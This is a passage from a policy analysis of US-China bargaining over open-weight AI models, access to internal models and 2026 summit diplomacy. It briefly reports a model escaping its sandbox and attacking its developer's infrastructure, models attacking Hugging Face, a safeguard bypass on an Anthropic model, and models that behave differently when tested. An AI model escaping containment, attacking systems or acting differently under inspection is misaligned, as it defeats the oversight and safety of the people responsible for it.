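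The closed state would gain 4 from examining the publishing state's released model and 6 from examining that state's internal model. It would lose 5 in secrecy by showing its own models, so its net gain is 4 + 6 − 5 = 5. The publishing state would gain 8 from examining the closed state's models. It would lose 1 by showing its released model and 5 by showing its internal one, so its net gain is 8 − 1 − 5 = 2.

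Both sides gain, but unequally. They can even this out with a side payment, which might be money but would more likely be a concession on something else, such as tariffs or chip exports. If they agree to share the gains equally, the closed state pays

payment = (closed state's gain − publishing state's gain) / 2

Here the closed state pays (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5, which leaves each side with 3.5. If the result were negative, the publishing state would pay instead.

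Suppose the publishing state's developers publish the weights before the talks begin. The closed state can then examine the released model without an agreement, so an agreement is worth only 6 − 5 = 1 to it. The publishing state has already borne the cost of 1 for showing that model, so it gains 8 − 5 = 3 from an agreement. The payment is (1 − 3) / 2 = −1, so the publishing state now pays 1.

| | Closed state's gain | Publishing state's gain | Who pays | Each side's gain after payment |
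|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 5 | 2 | Closed state pays 1.5 | 3.5 |
| After publication | 1 | 3 | Publishing state pays 1 | 2 |
| After publication, with a credible threat to stop future releases | 4 | 4 | Nobody | 4 |

The last row assumes that the publishing state can credibly threaten to end future releases if the talks fail. This would cost the closed state 3, because it could no longer test each new model, and would cost the publishing state 1 in lost business. The threat makes the no-deal outcome worse for both, so each has more to gain from an agreement. The closed state's gain rises from 1 to 4 and the publishing state's from 3 to 4, and neither has to pay. (Whether anyone would believe the threat is a separate question.)

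The figures in the last column can mislead because each row measures gains from a different no-deal outcome. Adding what each side gained or lost from publication itself makes the rows comparable. Without publication, each side ends up with 3.5. With publication and no threat, the closed state gets 4 without giving anything in return and 2 from the agreement, for a total of 6, while the publishing state loses 1 from publication and gains 2 from the agreement, for a total of 1. With the threat, the closed state ends up with 5 and the publishing state with 2, so the threat does not raise their combined total. In this example, the publishing state loses 2.5 by publishing first, and the threat recovers only 1 of that.

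Despite that loss, publishing was still worthwhile for the country as a whole if its companies gained more than 2.5 in customers, reputation and better domestic chips. But bargaining power was part of what the state gave up for those benefits, and the closed state has no reason to give it anything further in return.

Equal division is only an assumption. Schelling pointed out that any outcome within the bargaining range is better for both parties than no agreement, so the logic of the situation alone doesn't determine which one they reach. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds on Schelling and offers one explanation of how a particular division might arise. In its model, a party that backs down from a demand incurs a penalty. When that penalty is very high, the model predicts the division given by the Kalai solution, an established rule that fixes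 the ratio of the parties' gains.

The range itself doesn't depend on this assumption, and publication shifts it. Before publication, the closed state would be willing to give up as much as 5. Afterwards it would give up at most 1, however skilled the other side's negotiators are.

Publication also makes the agreement more fragile. Suppose the closed state decides that it would lose 7 instead of 5 by showing its internal model. An exchange would still bring it a net gain of 3 before publication, but a net loss of 1 afterward, so it would then refuse unless the publishing state compensated it.

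An example from Schelling explains what has gone wrong for the publishing state. Two parties, A and B, are considering two projects. Each project costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, and only one party can carry out each project. If they discuss the projects separately, B ends up paying for both, because each costs more than it is worth to A. But if B can refuse to do anything unless A carries out one of them, A must choose between getting nothing and paying 3 for two projects that are together worth 4 to it. A accepts, and B's costs fall by half.

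B's advantage comes entirely from linking the two projects, so B would lose it by finishing the first one before negotiating. A state whose developers publish weights before the talks has done much the same thing, because it can no longer offer the released model and the internal one as a package.

### Three earlier cases

In 1955, the US had a problem much like the one China has now. At a summit in Geneva that July, President Eisenhower proposed that the US and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Each side would have given the same thing, but Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about American bases and industry from maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, while the US knew very little about Soviet ones. Khrushchev dismissed the plan as espionage, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

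The worked bargain predicts this. The Soviet Union already had much of what the exchange offered, so an equal trade was worth less to it than to the US, and it would have needed something more to accept. The US instead got the information by flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, starting in July 1956.

The comparison with China has limits. American openness came from a free press and an open society, and Eisenhower could not have suspended it for an advantage in the talks. But Chinese companies release models one at a time and can stop. Khrushchev also had a reason to refuse almost any offer, since inspection would have revealed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared. American AI companies have the opposite reason for secrecy, because their internal models are probably better than the ones outsiders can use.

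The American disclosure of May 2010 is a better test of good faith. The US government chose to reveal that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile as of September 2009, a number it had previously kept secret. It had no commercial reason to publish the figure, and it presented the announcement as a step towards greater openness about nuclear weapons. Britain disclosed the maximum size of its own stockpile later that month. Russia and China did not publish comparable totals, then or later.

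China had a good reason to refuse, because its arsenal was much smaller and uncertainty about its size helped to protect it. Russia's behaviour is more revealing, because in April 2010 it had signed the New START treaty with the US, which required both countries to count their deployed strategic warheads, exchange data twice a year and allow up to 18 inspections annually. Russia was thus willing to provide detailed information when it received the same information in return (specific reciprocity), but it did not respond to a general example.

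The first Trump administration refused in 2019 to release the latest total for the US nuclear stockpile, and the Biden administration resumed publication in 2021. Neither decision led Russia or China to disclose their own totals.

A set of model weights is much more valuable to a rival than a stockpile total. Other governments could not check the American figure themselves and could use it only to adjust their estimates, whereas the US can run a Chinese model, test it and build on it. China's releases might therefore justify a larger response. But Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish, so their releases are weaker evidence of good intentions than the American disclosure was. Even that disclosure drew nothing in return from the two rivals it was most meant to influence.

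Chinese military researchers' use of Meta's Llama is the closest parallel to the present dispute, with the countries reversed. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science and other institutions had adapted an early Llama model to build a tool called ChatBIT. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against someone who already had the weights. Meta said that a single outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

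As far as the public record shows, Beijing offered nothing in return for Llama, and Washington asked for nothing. Americans debated whether companies should keep publishing such models. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors, which was a domestic response and not a demand on China. Both governments behaved as if anyone could use published weights without owing anything in return. China would have trouble arguing for a different rule now that its own companies are the main publishers.

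Beijing could point to some real differences from the Llama case. The US government had not made Llama's release part of its foreign policy, whereas Xi has personally called on the world to encourage open source. The Llama model behind ChatBIT was also small and well behind the best American models of 2024, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the top of a general index when it came out. And the Chinese researchers took Llama to use it, whereas CAISI mainly wants to know what Chinese models can do. Beijing could reasonably say that it has provided more than Meta did, but it would still have to explain why the US should give anything in return for access it already has.

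## What could each side ask to see of the other's internal models?

China would probably get little in return for weights its companies have already published. Each government could still make a reasonable case for seeing more, but the two cases conflict, mainly because they rest on different ideas of equal access.

### The case for each side

US testers can examine Chinese models far more closely than Chinese testers can examine the best American ones, which are stronger and so potentially more dangerous. A Chinese negotiator could argue that this gives China the better claim to inspection, and that Washington should now open some of its companies' models.

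The negotiator could add that China's open models have helped others defend themselves. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 how his company had defended itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. The safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's requests, so the team used an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

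This argument works even if publishing weights is not a concession, because it rests on a state's need for information rather than on what it is owed. But a state with weaker models always needs the information more, so the argument would let any state that is behind inspect whichever is ahead, and Washington has no obvious reason to accept that.

An American negotiator could reply that weights already released to the public don't count as a concession, so each side can trade only access to models it still keeps private. To see an American internal model, Beijing would have to show a Chinese one in return. This simple rule would spare the two governments from having to agree on what a set of weights is worth.

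The American side could also argue that published models reveal little about what Chinese companies hold back, so the US needs more access. The best example is MiniMax's M4, which the company weakened for general release.

This last argument is sound, but it applies to both countries. American companies also filter their hosted models, and Chinese officials know even less about what those companies have not released. If poor evidence entitles the US government to inspect MiniMax's internal models, it also entitles the Chinese government to inspect Anthropic's. The argument therefore supports mutual access better than a one-sided American demand.

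### Five ways to measure equal access

Suppose developers in a publishing state have published a model eight months behind the closed state's best hosted model, which is about the overall lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their internal model is two months ahead of their published one, and the closed state's developers have an internal model three months ahead of their hosted one. If we count months of progress from the published model, the publishing state's models are at 0 and 2, and the closed state's are at 8 and 11.

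At the start, the closed state has the weights of the model at 0. The publishing state can reach the model at 8 only through resellers and gets filtered answers. Neither can examine the other's internal model.

If equality means the same **depth of access**, the closed state owes white-box access to its hosted model. It could provide this without publishing the weights, by letting foreign testers work on a copy under supervision. Neither side owes any access to its internal models, because neither has access to the other's yet. This measure suits the publishing state because model quality doesn't count. The closed state would think it unfair for the same reason, since it would be opening its best product in exchange for a model that its own companies overtook eight months ago.

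If equality means the same **stage of release**, the two states exchange released models for released models and internal ones for internal ones. The closed state owes foreign testers an ordinary account with its hosted service, which Anthropic does not currently offer in China. Publishing weights never entitles a state to examine an internal model, so this measure turns the American argument about public files into a rule. But the closed state would give up more than it seems to in an exchange of internal models, because it would examine a model at 2 and reveal one at 11. It might regret offering the exchange if the other side accepted.

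If equality means the same **level of ability**, each state shows models as good as those it has seen. The publishing state has shown a model at 0, so the closed state owes access to an equally good one, roughly its own best model from eight months ago. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that was GPT-5. If the publishing state opened its internal model too, it would earn access to an American model from six months ago, but not to the current one, because it has nothing as good to offer.

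Which model the US would owe access to depends on who chooses the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, so the US would owe access to a much newer model than CAISI's figures imply. A Chinese negotiator could also cite Bloomberg Intelligence. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), it said in October that top Chinese models scored only about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks. An American negotiator could answer that the gap is wider on private tests.

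If equality means the same **information gained**, it depends on how much each side has learned about the other's best model by any route. Suppose that each government could at first place the other's internal model only within a 12-month range. The closed state's analysts test the published weights, assume the usual delay of one to three months before release, and estimate that the publishing state's internal model is five to seven months behind their own hosted one. This narrows their range from 12 months to two. The publishing state's analysts use system cards and some published scores to conclude that the closed state's internal model is up to six months ahead of its hosted one, which only halves their range.

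To even this out, the closed state owes its rival enough information to cut the rival's range from six months to two. It could do that without opening the model, by reporting the model's scores on tests that both governments trust. On hacking, the publishing state might be the one that owes information. If its developers weaken their models before release, as MiniMax did, testing the weights hardly narrows the closed state's range, so the closed state can ask for test results too.

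If equality means the same **security risk**, what each state shows should put it at equal risk. A senior Z.ai engineer has said that publishing changes little for China's security, because the US already has stronger models. The US would risk more by showing an internal model. In this example, that model is nine months ahead of the Chinese one, which at the recent pace of American progress is worth about 520 points on CAISI's scale. It would have about 20 times the odds of completing a given task, so it would succeed 95% of the time on a task that the Chinese model completes half the time. The US would lose some of that lead if Chinese engineers learned even part of how the model was built, so on this measure the closed state would have to show very little in return.

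The publishing state could instead define the risk as the danger that a model poses to the other country. The closed state would then owe more access, because its stronger model would most need inspection. The closed state could reply that anyone can misuse published weights. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American who takes that view would consider the releases a harm to the US rather than a favour.

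The table uses the narrower meaning of risk, the danger to the state that shows the model.

| Equal access means the same... | Closed state owes | Publishing state owes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | White-box access to its hosted model | Nothing more | Publishing state |
| Stage of release | An ordinary account for its hosted model | Its internal model, if it wants to see the closed state's | Closed state |
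| Level of ability | A model as good as its best one eight months ago | Nothing more, but it can't earn access to the best models | Closed state |
| Information gained | Test results that cut its rival's range from six months to two | Test results on hacking, if its developers weaken what they publish | Publishing state on general ability, closed state on hacking |
| Security risk | Little beyond the scores it already publishes | Its internal model and something extra, to see the closed state's | Closed state |

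The closed state does better in more rows, but that proves nothing, since a different choice of measures would give a different count. It benefits from any measure that takes quality or secrecy into account, because it has better models and more secrets. The publishing state has given deeper access, so it benefits if only depth of access counts. Each government can therefore propose a rule that sounds neutral, knowing in advance that it will do better under that rule.

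As a compromise, the closed state might give white-box access to a model that is eight months old, which would match the published weights in both depth of access and ability. Its companies would probably object even then, because an old model can reveal design choices they still use.

Of the five, information gained is the most suitable for talks about safety. It focuses on what each government needs to know, its result depends on the subject as well as on who is asking, and a state can give test results in return instead of models. But neither side can observe what the other has learned, and both have a reason to understate it.

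### What the two governments have agreed

So far the US and China have avoided this dispute. They have talked about incidents and testing methods, but their public agreements do not cover access to the models.

President Trump and Xi agreed to set up the current intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China from May 13 to 15, 2026. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement promised to end two years without formal discussion of AI risks. The previous meeting, in May 2024, led to a shared statement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, an aim that is hard to reconcile with open weights if taken literally.

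Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. As of September, the two governments had signed nothing on AI since the May meeting (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

The first session took place that month. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, a MOFCOM spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and said the US had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg. The setting makes it easier to link AI to other issues, because the same negotiators discuss tariffs and MOFCOM also drafted the proposed rules on sharing frontier models abroad. Beijing would already have the right officials at the talks if it ever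 wanted to trade access to models for something else.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 24, before the two leaders met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. A few hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

Their governments nevertheless announced two agreements. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would discuss the technology's risks and benefits and meet again by November, and the two sides would open a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both agreements but used the term "artificial intelligence" instead. CBS News'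 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six US technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He may see this as consistent with a hotline, which does not require either country to restrain its companies.

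Each government could still learn something about the other side's internal models through the incident channel. M4 was still an internal model when it escaped its sandbox and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure during testing. If the channel covers cases like that, a Chinese report would alert Washington to a model it could not yet download. The MiniMax incident would probably not qualify, though, if the channel covers only incidents that cross a border. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would count as an incident and what a notification would contain.

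Chinese negotiators seem to want to settle this. Someone on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three possible topics. The two sides could define what counts as a serious risk and a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. And they could bring more countries into the discussion. The second topic comes closest to the question of internal models, because a useful report of a model's escape would have to include some information about what the model can do.

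Bessent described the American expectations in a speech in New York on November 10. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would concern internal models but wouldn't give either country access to the other's. If CAISI explained how it tests for hacking skill, Beijing would learn what Washington considers dangerous, but not how well any American model performs. CAISI would also have to keep secret the tasks in private tests such as PortBench.

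### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and again called for human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

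Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to take major military action by itself. That would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions, so it is unclear how firmly Beijing considers itself bound. Neither account mentions the exchange of testing practices.

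*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips remained unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits.

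It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next session as due that month. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

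### What experts want on the agenda

Chinese experts began setting out conditions for the dialogue in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed reciprocity among her principles. According to aisafetychina's summary of her article, this means each side should share how it reports incidents, evaluates its models, tests them with simulated attacks, and detects fakes. She also says China would not accept a place in review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". CAISI's assessments of Chinese models come close to such a framework, since CAISI alone chooses the tests.

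Cai's version of reciprocity covers methods and warnings, but not models. She wants the talks to stick to a few serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and warns against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models as a threat. Anyone who wanted credit for China's published weights would have to bring them into the talks, and Cai wants to keep them out.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic. She prefers joint exercises, technical exchanges on how to evaluate safety, and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add more detailed rules. As summarised, neither proposal involves opening a model to foreign inspectors.

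The most explicit American argument for leaving access out of the US-China dialogue is in MacCarthy and Schonander's 2026 Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They think each government should explain how it tests models and reduces risks, without negotiating or making its own precautions depend on the other's. They reject a deal in which the US would allow China more powerful chips in return for China restraining its open models.

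MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts discuss how to make open models safer, but not whether China should publish them. Pressing China not to publish would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold back its companies, with safety as a pretext. It would also be inconsistent, because the Trump administration itself encourages open models in its July 2025 AI plan and attributes "geostrategic value" to them.

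They keep access to American models off the agenda for a more political reason. The group that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos for defence grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but it still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has called Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive". (Fable's first release, on June 9, came five weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Moonshot employee who rejected the distillation charge had counted only from July 1.)

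The June order also matters for any future bargain. An American company could not decide on its own to show a model to Chinese testers, because the US government has shown that it will use export controls to prevent this.

Other American experts would go further than Brookings. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo suggests red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. Both proposals would eventually require some way to check what companies have, which could include their internal models.

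James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the two countries are ready for this. According to China Daily, he rejected arms control as a framework for now at a Brookings event in October, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. That makes it hard to leave access until later, because the two governments need to know more about each other's models before they can agree on limits, and they can't learn much more about internal ones without some form of access.

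Two other speakers at the event suggested first steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually sharing more. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that engineers compare notes on sandboxes that can contain a model, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The second problem matters for access because even a full inspection of an internal model would be misleading if the model behaved well only while inspectors were present.

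Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a more ambitious plan to the UN Security Council in September. As Roytburg describes it, governments would first agree on small things, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. But Amodei spoke for a company, and shortly before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

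### Whether either government has asked for access

Neither government appears to have publicly asked for credit for open weights or to see the other's internal models. The Chinese announcements after the September and November summits contain no such request, and neither do press accounts of the White House's September fact sheet or of Bessent's speech. Officials may have raised the subject in private or in a less prominent statement.

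The nearest known case is a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, which Amodei refused, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The request was unofficial, and nothing suggests that the think tank offered published weights in return. In September, one of Xi's main requests was looser chip controls. This is understandable, since chips would help Chinese companies build better models, while Beijing would mostly learn from an inspection how far behind those companies are.

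Both governments speak of reciprocity. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, tied the AI dialogue to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and the September fact sheet was titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Neither side has said how it would measure reciprocity in access to AI models, so both can endorse the term.

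Each government also has a good reason not to ask. If Beijing demanded credit for its companies' weights, Washington could respond by asking for limits on what those companies publish, especially now that Bessent connects Chinese models with cyberattacks. Beijing would also be admitting that it can control the releases. If Washington asked to inspect MiniMax's internal models, it would invite a request to inspect Anthropic's, and Washington's own export order suggests how it would respond. Competition makes both governments more cautious. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes strong joint action very difficult.

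China may also be reluctant to settle such matters with the US alone. On November 16, after a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the US and nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). A private exchange of internal models between the two strongest AI powers would also be closed and exclusive.

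Both sides would find a request for test results easier to accept than a request for models. Each government could run the same agreed tests on its own companies' unreleased models and give the other the scores, without any weights crossing a border. CAISI's published scores for Mythos Preview are a partial precedent. Because GLM-5.2's weights are published, both governments could first run the tests on that model and compare results. If the scores matched, each would know that the other was running the tests in the same way, but it would still have to trust the other to report honestly on unreleased models.

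## Does publishing weights gain or cost a state bargaining power?

Even if Washington owes China nothing for published weights, publishing them could strengthen Beijing's position, because developers and governments around the world now use the models. A state gains bargaining power when failing to reach a deal becomes better for it or worse for the other side. If people use Chinese models instead of paying American companies, Washington has more to lose from a bad relationship with Beijing. But once the weights are published, Beijing can no longer threaten to withhold them.

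### How widely people use Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times and American models 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Qwen was further ahead in derivatives, the models that other developers make by adapting a published one. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen.

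More recent figures are larger but easier to misread. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares Qwen's 3 billion downloads with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But the 3 billion is a running total across all platforms, while the other two figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council. Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, nearly five times Google's figure and nine times Meta's.

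Counts of Qwen's derivatives vary too. Luong put the number at more than 100,000 in March. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site by August, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 in total.

None of these figures measures the number of users. As Lambert and Brand explain, automated systems download the same file repeatedly, while a company that copies a model once and runs it on its own servers counts as a single download. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. Among large models, American ones did surprisingly well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the report's download target for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs.

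China's lead in downloads comes mostly from small models, and from a company that now withholds the weights of its top model, Qwen4-Max. So China could probably keep much of that lead without publishing the weights of its strongest models.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, gives a better idea of actual use. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models' share of its traffic to the leading open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models of any kind on OpenRouter in one week of June were Chinese. OpenRouter probably overstates China's share of the whole market, since many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

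The evidence on American companies consists mostly of examples. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with the help of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in a version compressed by Nvidia, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Nvidia had added GLM-5.2 to its online catalogue on July 2 (NVIDIA, 2026). *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours restrictions, argues that American firms' use of Chinese models is displacing American open-source developers.

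### What China offers other countries

Beijing can promote its models through the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European standards project in China. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, as well as Russia and Iran. The organisation plans to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage members to build open-source projects together.

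Published weights suit this plan better than a hosted service because a government can adapt the model to local languages and keep its citizens' data in the country. Open models can also cost less to use. Gordon reports that DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of V4 Pro's output, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5's. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments and universities will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own or to depend entirely on closed ones. It also argues that the country supplying those models will have lasting influence over technical standards.

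But joining the organisation has so far required very little of its members. China's legislature ratified the agreement only in November, and the foreign ministry said China was taking the lead in doing so (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). Most of the other members (38 countries in all, by the ministry's count) had therefore probably not ratified it. SESEC considers it an open question whether they will adopt Chinese standards.

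Countries can take what they want from both the United States and China. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI under Pax Silica, an American project to build a supply chain for chips and AI that relies less on China. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think model builds on China's Qwen. But an Emirati assistant foreign minister came to Washington for the Pax Silica event and told Axios that his government wanted "strategic autonomy".

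### The American order of June 2026

The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 gave other countries a reason to prefer models they can download. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate AI models in this way.

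Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at almost the same time, but accounts disagree about the date. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the release on June 13, the day after the order. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, says Z.ai opened the model to paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16. NVIDIA also gives June 16 for the weights. The American dates in the table come from Anthropic's statement and its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

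| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm in Washington |
| June 13 | Z.ai opens GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| June 15 | Z.ai's shares rise by more than 30% |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| June 26 | The US government approves Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations |
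| June 30 | The US government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Z.ai used the timing to promote its model. It opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers at 17:21, according to GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026). Anthropic had received the order at the same time of day, and the choice was probably a joke at Washington's expense. Z.ai's announcement said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, promises "technical access without borders".

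Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order can have influenced only the launch date and the marketing. The jump in Z.ai's share price does not show what investors thought the weights were worth, because on June 15 nobody outside the company could download them, and Z.ai could have cut off its subscribers as easily as Anthropic had.

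The episode is better evidence about America's power to ration access. The order was prompted by Amazon researchers finding a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and reproduced the one working attack that Fable had written. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

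An order that kept Mythos 5 from foreigners did deny them something, because no published Chinese model came close to the best American ones at advanced hacking that summer. Chinese models mainly weaken American control over abilities that are several months old. The US can still restrict access to the newest abilities for about as long as Chinese models take to match them.

Washington lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after 18 days, and the reasons on the public record concern safeguards and risk rather than Chinese competition. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the withdrawal after his department reassessed the risk that the models might reach the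 wrong users. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models before release. The dispute therefore gave Washington, but not Beijing, a better view of at least one American company's internal models.

The damage to trust may last longer than the order. Paul Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would reconsider which models they build on. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin", according to Axios. China may not get all of that demand. Triolo also named France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, and Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences. Two days after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, which it had built on Qwen, a Chinese model.

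### Whether users of downloaded weights depend on China

Z.ai's promise of access without borders also weakens Beijing's bargaining position. If nobody can take a model away from its users, the Chinese government can't threaten to do so.

Suppose a ministry uses a Chinese model worth 10 a month to it, in arbitrary units, and new releases add 1 to that value every month. Then the supplier cuts the ministry off. If the ministry used a hosted service, it loses the model's whole value, which is 11 in the first month and 12 in the second. If it has the weights, it keeps the old model and loses only the improvements, which are worth 1 in the first month and 2 in the second. The total loss depends on how long the ministry needs to switch to another supplier.

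| Time needed to switch | Loss with a hosted model | Loss with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
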